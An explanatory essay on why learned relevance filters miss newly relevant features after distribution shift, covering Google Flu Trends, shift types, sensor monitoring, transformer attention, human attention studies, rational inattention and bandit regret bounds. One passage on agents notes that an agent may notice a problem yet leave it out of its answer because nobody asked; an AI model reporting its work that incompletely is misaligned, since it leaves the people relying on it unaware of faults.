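# Attention allocation under distribution shift: why learned relevance filters miss newly relevant features

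## What a relevance filter is and how a change in the environment defeats it

Attention allocation is the division of limited capacity among competing inputs. People in a crowded room do it, as do sensor networks, statistical models and AI systems working through a pile of documents. Systems that learn how to divide their capacity come to ignore inputs that have not helped them before. This saves effort while conditions stay the same. When conditions change, the system may need an input it has learned to ignore, and because it ignores that input, it may never receive the evidence of its mistake.

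### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is a well-documented case from public health. It used people's web searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures with a delay of one to two weeks, while search counts were ready in a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe how they built the model in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took weekly counts of 50 million common American search queries and tested how well each query alone could reproduce the CDC's figures in nine regions. They then ranked the queries by score and combined the top ones until the fit to held-out weeks stopped improving, at 45 queries. The final model's only input was the combined share of those 45 queries among all searches. Over 42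 later weeks, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The CDC gave no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the developers left those weeks out of the fitting. Their data included only ordinary seasonal flu. Their ranking also could not separate queries that rise because people are ill from queries that rise because it is winter. Searches about high school basketball reached the top 100, and accuracy dropped steeply once query number 81, "oscar nominations", was added to the sum. The developers were concerned that "aggressive filtering might accidentally eliminate valuable data", so they fitted 450 million models instead of discarding the obviously unrelated queries beforehand. They cut the queries from 50 million to 45 after fitting the models.

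In the spring of 2009 a new strain of influenza, H1N1, reached the United States. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, an evaluation by Google and CDC staff, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found that the original model's correlation with the official figures was 0.91 before the pandemic and 0.29 during its first wave, from late March to early August. Queries about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up 48% of the model's search volume, and during that wave people searched for them less often than the amount of illness would have implied. Google refitted the model that September with the spring data included. The new version used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old one, and the share of search volume from queries about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%. The new model's correlation was 0.945 for the first wave, which had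 been used in the refit, and 0.985 for the second, which is a better test because its data were mostly new to the model.

A harsher outside evaluation, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), found that the original model missed the spring wave altogether, with estimates of the extra illness 30 to 40 times too low. But it also reported a high correlation for that wave (an R² of 0.91 nationally). Cook and colleagues start four weeks earlier and leave out two weeks of intense media coverage around the beginning of May. With so few data points, these differences in the weeks covered probably explain much of the gap between the two correlations. Correlation is a poor measure here because a nearly flat curve scores well if it rises and falls in time with a steep one. Both evaluations found that the model underestimated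 the illness.

Filtering can still improve prediction. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) used the same pandemic to choose search terms, and nine terms chosen this way predicted later flu seasons better than the full list of 42 in four of six test periods. Flu Trends itself could have been improved. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019), whose data begin after the spring wave, calculates that a simple correction using recent official figures would have cut its later squared error by 44%. The error came to light because the CDC counted patients independently of Google's model, a check that many filters lack.

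### Terms

A *feature* is any part of the input that a system can use separately, such as a sensor reading, a visual property, a word, a file or the weekly count of one search query. The *processing budget* is the amount of input a system can read, store or compute on in a given time. A *relevance filter* is any learned rule that decides which features get the processing budget. In Flu Trends, the filter was a ranking of search queries that kept only the top 45. Google had plenty of computing power, so scarce data was at least as important a reason to filter as limited processing. Nobody can reliably estimate 50 million separate weights from the 1,152 data points the developers had.

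A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which the filter was learned and those in which it is used. A *newly relevant feature* is one that did not help before the shift but does after it. Here a feature helps only if it adds something to the features already in use. This is narrower than the definition in *A Survey on Feature Drift Adaptation*, where Barddal, Gomes and colleagues (2016) count a feature as relevant if adding it to some set of other features changes the probabilities of the outcomes. By their definition, a second thermometer beside the first is relevant because it would help a system that had no other, but a sensible filter would still drop it.

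The flu symptom queries seem to have been redundant, like that second thermometer. The refitted model matched the years before the pandemic slightly better than the original had (0.94 against 0.91), so its queries must already have carried information about flu. The original model didn't need most of them until the complication queries stopped tracking the illness.

Other features are irrelevant at first and become relevant later. Barddal and colleagues describe a collection of 9,324 e-mails in which each of 39,917 words is a feature for telling spam from legitimate mail. Starting around the 1,500th message, the words "directed" and "info" gradually swap places in how informative they are, and the classifiers become less accurate.

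### Three kinds of change

A model predicts an outcome Y from inputs X. The probability of seeing both together is P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is given that input. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, follow the usual practice of classifying shifts by which factor changes. A change in P(X) is a covariate shift, and a change in P(Y|X) is a concept shift. Textbooks add label shift, in which some outcomes become more common while each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. For relevance filters, a change of task is worth treating separately from both covariate and concept shift.

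**The inputs change.** *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Suppose the model has to find cars. By day their outlines are enough, so a filter can safely ignore small pairs of bright points. At night the outlines disappear and the model has to rely on headlamps. A pair of headlamps indicates a car both by day and at night. Only the mix of images has changed, and the new images lack the visible outlines that made headlamps redundant.

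**The relation changes.** Take two independent inputs, X₁ and X₂, with the same mean and a variance of 1, and let the outcome be Y = X₁ + noise. A filter that keeps X₁ and drops X₂ loses no accuracy. If the rule becomes Y = X₂ + noise, the filtered system's mean squared error rises by 2. Ignoring both inputs and always guessing the average outcome would give an error only 1 above its original error. *Explanation Shift* (2022) uses a more general version of this swap, in which two inputs exchange unequal weights, to show how hard such a change can be to detect. The inputs have the same distribution as before, and so do the outcomes, so the change can be detected only by examining inputs and outcomes together.

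**The task changes.** A camera system on a conveyor belt sorts apples by ripeness and has learned to use colour and ignore texture. The owner then asks it to pick out bruised apples. The apples are the same, and ripeness and bruising show on the skin as they did before, but texture now matters because the target Y has changed. This could count as concept shift, but it differs in practice because a person knows about the change and can announce it.

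These kinds are less separate than they look, because a filter can turn one into another. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) works through a model that predicts employment from data collected in West Virginia, with education missing from its inputs. In Maryland people tend to have more education. With education E left out, what the model estimates is an average over education levels:

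P(Y|X) = Σₑ P(Y|X, E = e) · P(E = e|X)

The second factor differs between the states, so P(Y|X) differs too, even if education affects employment in the same way in both. When a model leaves out an input, a change in that input appears as a change in the relation between the remaining features and the outcome. A modeller who looks only at those features will find that something has changed, but will have no education variable to explain it.

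A shift can also give a feature values it never took before. Chen and Xia prove that the standard measure of concept shift then has no definite value, because the old data do not determine how inputs relate to outcomes in the new region. Their remedy is to compare each new point mainly with nearby old ones. A relevance filter has the same problem with a feature that never varied during learning, because the data gave no reason to keep the feature and no evidence that it was harmless.

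### A machine with 101 sensors

For example, a monitoring system might have to warn of faults in a factory machine with 101 sensors. Over months of operation, only sensor 1 has predicted faults, so the system has learned to read sensor 1 and skip the other 100. Then a mechanic replaces a part, and faults begin somewhere else in the machine. Sensor 58 now predicts them, while sensor 1 keeps giving normal readings.

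What happens next depends on how the system learns about faults. If every fault stops the machine, the system learns about them quickly, but it must still search 100 candidates to find that number 58 is the relevant one. If the faults are hairline cracks that only an inspection can reveal, and the operators inspect only after a warning, the system receives *contingent feedback*, which arrives only for the options a learner chose to take. Because the system gives no warning, nobody inspects the machine or finds the cracks, and the system's record looks better than ever.

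A filter can act at four places between the sensor and the warning, and the repair depends on which one it is.

| Where the filter acts | In the machine | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system senses | It never polls the other 100 sensors | Start polling them. Readings from before that moment do not exist |
| What it stores | It polls all 101 and deletes 100 of the readings | Stop deleting. The old readings are gone unless somebody kept a copy |
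| What it weights | All readings are on disk, but 100 of them have a weight of zero | Fit new weights, once enough faults have occurred since the part changed |
| What it acts on or reports | It computes a warning from sensor 58, but its report covers only sensor 1 | Change the instruction, the alarm threshold or the report. This needs no new data and no training |

Research on animal and robot sensing makes a distinction similar to the one between the sensing row and the weighting row. In *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, Tummala and Hartmann (2026) distinguish control over which signals physically reach a sensor from the allocation of internal resources among signals that have already arrived. An animal does the first when it turns its eyes, and a listener does the second when sitting still and following one voice in a loud room. The listener can switch to another voice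 at will, but switching cannot recover a sound that never reached the ear.

Flu Trends belongs mainly in the weighting row. Google still had the search counts for queries outside the chosen 45 and could fit a new model to them without collecting new search data. The new version still did not go live until 24 September 2009, more than seven weeks after the first wave had ended. Refitting needs outcomes from the new conditions, and those take time to accumulate. All four failures look the same from the outside, because in each case the machine breaks down without any warning from the system.

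### Attention in people and in transformers

Psychologists have long called this kind of selection "attention." *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) defines attention as the ability to concentrate cognitive resources on one part of what one perceives, thinks about or has to do. Theories disagree about why people select. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, some of the most influential theories trace selection to the brain's limited capacity for processing several complex stimuli at once. Rival theories don't assume this limit. In one, people must select in order to keep to a single coherent course of action. In another, selection is the weighting of sensory information by how precise the brain expects it to be. Of these, the capacity theories match the idea of a processing budget.

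In AI the word has a narrower technical meaning. A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token at a time and consults the earlier tokens at every step. For each token the network computes a key, which serves as a kind of label, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The current position issues a query. The network compares the query with each key to get a score sᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

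wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights add up to 1, so when one token's weight rises, the total weight of the others falls. No weight is exactly zero, but some are very small. With 1,000 tokens, one scoring 10 and the rest 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.96 and each of the others about 0.00004. Each of those others is practically ignored, but only for that step. The next token brings a new query, which can give most of the weight to a token that previously had almost none. A transformer also runs many such comparisons in parallel and in successive layers, each with its own weights.

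Attention in a transformer is a limit in the psychologist's sense only when tokens drop out of the calculation. As long as every token stays in, the network reads all of them, and a bad allocation means only that it weights them badly. To avoid recomputing old keys and values, the system stores them in the *KV cache*, which grows with every token and has to be read through for each new one. Some methods save time by skipping most entries at a given step, which leaves them available for the next query. Others save memory by eviction, which removes entries permanently, like the deleted sensor readings.

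The budget is tighter for *agents*. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, for instance to open a file, run a program or search the web, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Each result adds tokens to the context. A long job can overflow the window, so agents commonly use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary. An agent can miss something in any of the four ways. It may never open the file that matters, or its summary may omit the file. It may have the file in its context but give it almost no weight. Or it may notice the problem but not mention it in its answer because nobody asked.

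There are five views on how to deal with this problem. The first is to filter hard, reading only sensor 1, and relearn when results get worse. The second is to always use a set part of the budget to read the ignored sensors, which takes more resources as their number grows. The third is to wait for surprise, using anomaly detection to test whether current data depart from what was expected and looking more widely only after an alarm. The fourth is to discard nothing and select at the moment of use. The fifth is to build the input afresh for each task, which for a language model means choosing each time what text and data to give it (context construction). These views differ on three questions. The first is whether a filter can discover what it is leaving out from the inputs it still reads. Relearning on demand and waiting for surprise both assume that it can. The second is whether a system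 that misses a newly relevant feature never learned it, or learned it but does not use it, in which case new weights may be enough. The third is whether capable language models act on important information that their task did not mention. If they do not, keeping everything or putting the right file into the context will not by itself lead the model to give the warning.

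## The view that filtering hard is right and relearning is cheap enough

People who favour filtering hard accept that a filter will sometimes drop an input that later matters. They argue that useless inputs slow a learner down all the time, while a dropped input hurts its performance only after a change makes that input relevant, and only until the learner has relearned to use it.

### What it costs to learn about everything

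Suppose the monitoring system in the factory has to predict wear, measured as a number, and only sensor 1 carries any information about it. The sensor readings are independent and normally distributed, and the system fits one weight per sensor by least squares, the standard method of minimising squared error. With d sensors, n examples and random noise of variance σ², errors in the estimated weights add on average

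σ² · d / (n − d − 1)

to the squared error on new data. With 200 examples and all 101 sensors this comes to 1.03σ², which roughly doubles the error that noise makes unavoidable. With sensor 1 alone it comes to 0.005σ². Each useless sensor gets a weight slightly different from zero, and a hundred small mistakes add up. The problem fades as data accumulate (2,000 examples bring the penalty for all 101 sensors down to 0.05σ²), but a learner in a changing environment may not have that long. Other fitting methods reduce the penalty, several of them by setting most weights to zero, which makes them relevance filters too.

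Skipping inputs saves computation, as sparse attention does in transformers, but Kruschke and Hullinger (2010) argue in *Evolution of attention in learning* that selective attention would be worth having even if capacity were unlimited. Their example is a camera that records every moment forever. Because no situation repeats exactly, a learner with such a camera would still have to decide which similarities between past and present matter.

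To test the idea, Kruschke and Hullinger simulated the evolution of small neural networks that had to tell edible objects from inedible ones. They ran 50 populations of 100 networks for 4,000 generations. Six cues described each object and its surroundings. Two of these, I and J, marked the context, such as high or low tide. In context I, cues A and B determined whether the object was edible while C and D were noise, and in context J the roles were reversed. Each network saw 80 objects in its lifetime and received the correct answer after each one. The context switched every four objects. Fitness was accuracy over the whole lifetime, so slow learners left fewer offspring. In the first generation, no cue could strengthen or suppress another.

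In 43 populations the networks evolved learned attention, in which context cues quickly turned the internal signals of other cues up or down. Four populations learned the task without it, and three got stuck on a simpler design that could judge at most seven of the eight kinds of object correctly. The networks with attention were clearly the fittest. They also reproduced a quirk of human learning. People first learn that cues 1 and 2 together predict outcome E, and later that cues 1 and 3 together predict outcome L. The two pairs appear equally often overall, yet people who then see cue 1 alone choose E about 70% of the time, and people who see cues 2 and 3 together choose L about 65% of the time. The usual explanation is that people learning the second pair shift their attention away from cue 1 because it already predicts E. The simulation did not reward this pattern of choices, so its appearance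 is good evidence that the networks used something like human attention.

The advantage was largest when the context changed at intermediate rates and small when it switched only once in a lifetime. After a single switch, a network with high learning rates can overwrite what it learned before, because the old context never returns. Attention was useful mainly because old contexts came back and a visible cue identified the current one. Replacing a part in a machine is usually a single change with no such cue, so this experiment supports filtering more strongly for stable and recurring conditions than for a feature that becomes permanently relevant after a single change.

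### How people search for what matters

Yael Niv's group at Princeton has studied the same problem in people. In the usual form of their task (Cognitive Atlas, *Dimensions task*), a participant chooses among three objects that differ in dimensions such as colour, texture and shape. Only one dimension determines reward. If it is colour, the red object might earn a point 75% of the time and the other two 25% of the time. After 15 to 25 choices, the relevant dimension switches. In *Inferring Relevance in a Changing World* (Wilson and Niv, 2012), it could switch without warning.

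An ideal learner would use Bayesian inference, keeping a probability for every feature that might be the relevant one and revising all of them after each result. With three colours, three textures and three shapes, there are nine candidates, and each starts at 1/9. If a red striped square earns a point, the point was three times as likely under "red", "striped" or "square" as under any of the other six. Those three rise to 1/5 each and the rest fall to 1/15. The learner must also allow for the relevant feature changing at any moment. A serial hypothesis tester does much less computation. It guesses "red", keeps choosing red objects while they earn points, and tries another guess when they stop.

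Wilson and Niv found that selective attention with serial hypothesis testing described people's choices better than full Bayesian inference did. This doesn't show that filtering earns more points. Wilson and Niv call the human strategy suboptimal, and the ideal calculation is easy in a task this small. They conjecture that the brain relies on shortcuts because the general problem is too demanding to solve exactly, and that it uses them even where it doesn't need to. The number of candidate combinations does grow quickly with the number of features. If any combination of 101 sensors might matter, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ candidates.

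Later work from the group suggests that people filter less strictly. Song, Baah and colleagues (2022), in *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, had participants build objects by choosing their features, and concluded that people combine testing one idea at a time with gradual learning about many features in parallel. Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic interaction between reinforcement learning and attention in multidimensional environments*, measured attention with eye tracking and brain scans. They found that attention affected both what people chose and what they learned from the result, so a person who ignores a dimension also learns less about it. What people learned then redirected their attention.

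### A rule for moving attention

The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed a rule for this redirection in 1975. Let V be how strongly a cue predicts an outcome, λ what actually happens (1 for food, 0 for none) and α the attention the cue receives. After each trial the prediction of cue A changes by

ΔV_A = θ · α_A · (λ − V_A)

where θ is a learning rate. Attention to A rises if A predicted the outcome better than the other cues present, that is, if |λ − V_A| < |λ − V_X|, where V_X is the prediction from those other cues. Otherwise it falls. The rival Pearce-Hall rule gives more attention to cues whose consequences are still surprising, and it fits better with the view that a system should wait for surprise.

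For example, an animal sees a light and hears a tone on every trial. The light starts with a prediction of 0.6 and the tone with 0.2, and each has an attention of 0.5. Mackintosh's rule gives only the direction in which attention moves, so the step size can be chosen freely. This example uses a step of 0.1 and θ = 0.5. Food arrives on the first two trials but not on the third.

| Trial | Food | Light's error | Tone's error | Attention to light afterwards | Attention to tone afterwards |
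|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | No | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The light predicts food better at first and gains attention, and the animal learns about it faster for an error of a given size. One missing meal reverses the trend, as a supporter of filtering would hope. But the tone gained attention on the third trial only because it had predicted food less confidently, and it may have nothing to do with the new situation. The rule also needs the tone's prediction on every trial, even when the tone gets little attention, so the animal must keep hearing it.

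Learned attention of this kind is known to make it harder to learn about features that were previously irrelevant. Kruschke and Hullinger cite many experiments in which adults first learn that colour decides the outcome and shape doesn't. The experimenters then switch to new colours and shapes. People learn a new rule about colour more easily than one about shape, because they are still attending to colour.

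### When the best amount of attention is zero

Economists have a separate argument for ignoring things, which applies even to someone who already knows how much each feature matters. In models of rational inattention, a decision-maker pays for information by the unit. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, builds on the standard version, in which the decision-maker maximises

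expected payoff − c · I

Here c is the payoff the decision-maker gives up per unit of information, and I is the mutual information between their choice and the state of the world, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

A short calculation shows how the best amount can be exactly zero. Suppose a feature varies normally with variance σ², independently of the others, and a wrong estimate of it costs w times the squared error. Buying I units of information reduces the remaining variance to σ² · exp(−2I). The total cost of dealing with this feature is then

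w · σ² · exp(−2I) + c · I

The first small amount of information reduces the loss by 2wσ² per unit, and each further amount reduces it by less. If 2wσ² is no more than c, the sensor isn't worth reading. With c = 1, the best amount to read is about 1.04 units from a sensor for which wσ² is 4, and none from one for which it is 0.4, even though reading the second would make the estimate slightly better.

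These zeros depend on how the model penalizes acquiring information. Engh extends the model by adding a penalty for finding out what each option contains. Every available kind of option then keeps some chance of being chosen, even a kind that is worse in all circumstances, because the penalty for ruling it out completely would be too large. That remaining chance reflects the decision-maker's errors rather than an effort to monitor the options.

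A limit on the number of observations can have the same effect as a price. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (Soloviev and Halpern, 2020) gives an example in which a tester has to judge whether the statement "v₁ or v₂" is true. Each variable is true with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The tester may make two tests, each of which is right with probability 3/4. A correct judgement earns 1, a wrong one loses 16, and declining to judge earns 0. A judgement is therefore worthwhile only if the tester is more than 16/17 (about 94.1%) sure of it.

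With two tests, the best strategy is to test one variable twice and ignore the other, although both matter equally. If the tester tests each variable once and both results are positive, each variable still has a 1/4 chance of being false, so the whole statement is false with probability 1/16. The tester is then 93.75% sure, which is just too little, and judging would lose 0.0625 on average. If the tester instead tests v₂ twice and both results are positive, v₂ is 90% likely to be true. Even if v₂ is false, v₁ has an even chance of making the statement true, so the tester is 95% sure and gains 0.15 on average by judging. With four tests, the tester may switch to the other variable after a negative result, but staying with the first remains optimal as long as its tests come out positive.

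Soloviev and Halpern found similar neglect in a substantial fraction of the logical formulas they examined. They also showed that the best strategy is, in general, too hard to compute. A tester who picks variables at random has a positive expected payoff whenever any strategy does, though it may be much smaller than the best strategy's.

Both arguments assume that the decision-maker knows what each feature is worth. Suppose the statement that matters changes from "v₁ or v₂" to "v₁" alone, and nobody tells the tester, who keeps testing v₂ twice. The test results look the same as before, but the tester's judgements are now right only half the time and lose 7.5 each on average. A tester who sees those losses will soon start testing v₁.

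### Relearning after a change

*Selective Particle Attention* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2020) directly tests how well a relevance filter recovers. Its method, SPA, is designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. SPA takes 512 features of each image from VGG-16, a network already trained to recognise objects, and leaves that network unchanged. It then finds which features predict reward by using a particle filter, a method that keeps a sample of guesses when there are too many possibilities to check them all.

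Each of SPA's 250 guesses, or particles, marks each of 512 features as relevant or not. Some particles shift towards the features that are most active in the current images. The program then predicts the reward from each particle's chosen features and draws a new set of 250, in which accurate particles tend to appear several times and inaccurate ones tend to disappear. Each feature gets attention in proportion to the share of particles that include it. This resembles Mackintosh's rule, which Blakeman and Mareschal cite, except that whole combinations of features compete.

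In one task, SPA chose among photographs from three categories. Only one category earned a reward, and which one it was could change every 50 trials. In all 20 sets of categories tested, SPA did better than a version that attended to all 512 features. It kept its advantage on new photographs after Blakeman and Mareschal froze all of its learned weights except attention, so changing which features it attended to was enough to follow the changes in reward.

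The second task was a simple video game in which the program caught falling shapes and one shape earned a reward. After 1,000 episodes, the rewarded shape changed without warning. SPA's score dropped sharply but stayed above its starting level, then recovered. A version that attended to a fixed random subset of features fell back to its starting level and recovered slowly. A version that attended to everything showed no sign of learning before or after the change.

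That last result is weaker evidence about change than it seems, because the program had not learned anything that it could then adapt. It shows that 1,000 episodes were too few for this program to learn from all 512 features at once. Given far more experience, other programs had already learned video games from raw images without a separate filter of this kind. In an easier version of the game, where all the objects looked alike and only their appearance changed, the program that attended to everything learned slowly and kept improving through the change. The comparison may also have favoured SPA because attention summed to 1 in every program. Attending to everything therefore multiplied each feature by 1/512, while SPA could concentrate the same total on fewer features and pass on stronger signals.

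A later simulation separates the effect of the filter from the effect of feedback. *Modeling Attention during Dimensional Shifts with Counterfactual and Delayed Feedback* (Malloy, Seow and Gonzalez, 2025) compared four kinds of simulated learner on a task much like Niv's, with a change halfway through 100 trials. One kind stored every past choice with all its features and used them to calculate how much information each feature gave about reward. When a different dimension became relevant and feedback was immediate, this learner did worse at first, as people do, but finished ahead of the other three. When the learners saw only their total reward after every ten choices, all four finished at about the same level. Malloy and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested people with both delayed feedback and a changed dimension.

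Relearning was quick in both of these systems partly because the filter discarded no features. SPA computes all 512 features for every image and changes only their weights, and the learner with a memory keeps the features it currently ignores. A filter that stops collecting the inputs it ignores will be much slower to find the ones that become relevant.

In the factory example, relearning is about ten times slower when the system can read only one ignored sensor at a time than when it has stored all the readings. Suppose every fault stops the machine, sensor 58 reads high before every fault, and each of the other 99 ignored sensors reads high half the time by chance. If all the readings are on disk, each fault rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so after ten faults sensor 58 will probably be the only one left. If the system can read only one extra sensor at a time, it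 needs two faults on average to rule out each wrong one. It has to rule out about 50 before it reaches sensor 58, which takes about 100 faults.

Both searches require the learner to receive feedback on its errors. Kruschke and Hullinger's networks received the right answer after every object, and SPA received its rewards regardless of what it attended to. When feedback is contingent, as with the hairline cracks, the learner receives no error signal, so neither search begins and the false belief survives. Psychologists call this a learning trap.

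## Watching the ignored inputs all the time, and what it costs

Without outside correction, a learner can leave such a trap only by collecting evidence that it predicts will be useless. Supporters of *background monitoring* want a system to do this routinely, using a set share of its budget to check features it currently rates as irrelevant. They accept that most of these readings will be useless. In the factory, the system would still read the other 100 sensors occasionally.

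The case for monitoring ignored inputs rests largely on a mathematical result about learners that see only the outcomes of their own choices. Similar mathematics gives a rough estimate of how much monitoring is enough.

### Bandits and regret

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine. Each arm gives random rewards whose average the learner does not know. After each round, the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, so all its feedback is contingent on its choices. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, trace the model back to clinical trials, where the arms are treatments whose effectiveness is unknown.

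*Regret* is the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. If one arm pays 0.5 on average and another pays 0.4, every pull of the second adds 0.1 to the regret. When the averages never change, the regret of good algorithms grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. A standard one is UCB (upper confidence bound). In each round, it pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus such as √(ln t / (2n)), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times that arm has been pulled. The bonus of a neglected arm grows slowly with t, so UCB keeps returning to poor arms, but less and less often.

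If the averages can change, researchers measure regret against whichever arm is best at each moment.

### The Garivier-Moulines bound

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that a learner with very low regret in a stable world must do badly in some changing one. Suppose that for part of the run a poor arm becomes the best, while the other arms pay the same as before. Then

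R_change ≥ C · T / R_stable

Here R_stable is the expected regret if nothing changes. R_change is the expected regret with the hidden improvement, averaged over the times when it might happen. C depends on the arms' rewards but not on T.

The proof turns on how little a learner finds out about an arm it rarely pulls. Take two arms that pay either 1 or 0, with averages of 0.5 and 0.4, over 1,000,000 rounds. During one stretch, the second arm's average rises to 0.6. A learner that would pull the second arm 200 times in the stable world has a regret there of 200 × 0.1 = 20. In a stretch of about 55,000 rounds, those pulls come to about 11. Each of them gives only a little evidence about whether the arm's average is 0.4 or 0.6. The usual measure of that evidence, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

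α = 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.081

per pull, or about 0.89 for 11 pulls. By a standard inequality (Pinsker's), this much evidence can change the probability of anything the learner does by at most √(0.89/2), which is about two thirds. On average, then, the learner spends at least about a third of the stretch on the wrong arm and loses 0.1 in each of those rounds.

A learner that pulls the second arm 20,000 times collects the same 11 rewards in about 550 rounds, so it can react to a hidden improvement after losing much less reward.

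| Pulls of the worse arm in a stable world | Regret if nothing changes | Rounds needed for 11 pulls | Least average loss from a hidden improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | about 55,000 | about 1,700 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | about 550 | about 17 |

The last column comes from working through the inequality in the proof, which supports a C of only about 0.037 for these arms. The constants that Garivier and Moulines print appear too large. In the 2008 preprint, C is about 0.146, which would give bounds of 7,300 and 73. In the version published in 2011, *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*, C is about 0.082, which would give 4,100 and 41. The bounds for the two learners differ by a factor of 100 with all three constants.

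The second learner monitors more than it needs to. It keeps the loss from a hidden improvement small, but its extra pulls add 2,000 to its regret. The product of the two regrets is at least C · T, so no learner can get both below √(C · T). With the smallest constant, that bound is about 190 in this example, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm about 1,900 times, or roughly once every 500 rounds.

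An algorithm like UCB, whose regret in a stable world grows like log T, must therefore have regret of at least order T/log T in some changing world. Going from a million rounds to a hundred million raises log T by a third but multiplies T/log T by 75. Besson and colleagues conclude that a learner should pull every arm regularly, even one that is clearly worse. For A arms and Υ changes, they suggest pulling each arm at intervals of order √(A · T/Υ) rounds.

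The loss is smaller for a learner with modest aims. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) studies learners that need only an arm above some threshold and lose nothing while they have one. If the environment changes even once, their regret generally can't stay constant as the run gets longer. But the best achievable regret is of order L · log T for L stable periods, far less than √T. This is probably because such a learner can safely miss an improvement in another arm, and it sees a decline in the arm it is already pulling. The factory system doesn't get this warning from sensor 1, which keeps giving normal readings after it stops being useful.

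### Forgetting, probing and detecting

The older remedies reduce the influence of old rewards. Discounted UCB multiplies each past reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every round that has passed since, and sliding-window UCB counts only the most recent rounds. With both methods, an arm's bonus grows as its old pulls fade, until UCB tries the arm again, so the learner keeps monitoring arms it had stopped choosing. Garivier and Moulines show that with a fixed number of changes, both methods come within a logarithmic factor of the √T limit. To tune them, the designer must know the length of the run and the number of changes. For a million rounds and two changes, Garivier and Moulines's formula gives a window of about 5,300 rounds.

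Forgetting old rewards matters because an average over many of them changes slowly. In one of their 10,000-round simulations, one arm's average reward rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. Ordinary UCB found the improvement quickly because it had rarely pulled that arm, so the arm's bonus was still large. After the drop, it took very long to return to an arm averaging 0.5. An arm with 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9 needs another 8,000 averaging 0.4 before its overall average falls to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds were left.

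The same inertia can defeat a learner that monitors all the time. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) analyses ε-greedy, which pulls a random arm with probability ε and otherwise the arm with the best average so far. In the paper's example, one arm always pays 0.5, while another pays 0 for the first half of the run and 1 for the second. The second arm's average stays below 0.5 until the learner has collected as many ones from it as it collected zeros in the first half. The learner still samples that arm by chance at the same rate, so catching up takes about as long as the first half did. Raising ε doesn't help, because the learner then collects more zeros in the first half too. Whatever the value of ε, the worst-case regret over T pulls is at least T/8.

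A sliding window limits how long old data can slow the learner's response to a change, but it also makes the learner keep relearning what it already knew. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that the worst-case regret of sliding-window UCB grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) for any window length, even with at most one change. The regret of EXP3.S stays near √T. Garivier and Moulines's better guarantee for sliding windows holds when the arms differ by a fixed amount, but the hard cases behind the T^(2/3) bound include nearly equal arms.

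A designer can also require the monitoring directly, which is known as *forced exploration*. Qi, Guo and Zhu (2024) use a simple version in *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems*. The learner pulls the arm with the best average reward unless another arm has gone unpulled for longer than a set limit, in which case it pulls that arm. The limit can keep growing in a stable environment, but in a changing environment they reset it at regular intervals, because once the limit exceeds the length of the run, forced exploration stops and the learner can miss later changes.

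*Detection-augmented* methods use the forced pulls to decide when to forget. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) combines any good algorithm for stable worlds with a change detector and a schedule of forced pulls. In each cycle, the learner pulls every arm once and then follows the ordinary algorithm. The detector checks each arm's record for a shift in its average, using a change-point test, the main tool of those who prefer to wait for surprise. If it finds one, the learner discards everything and starts again.

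Huang and colleagues explain why the detector isn't enough without the schedule. The detector needs on the order of log T rewards from an arm to notice a change, and UCB pulls a poor arm only about that many times in the entire run, so the alarm could come when the run is nearly over. The schedule is unnecessary, they say, when the ordinary algorithm already pulls poor arms about √(T log T) times. Those pulls are enough to monitor the arms, but they add to the algorithm's regret.

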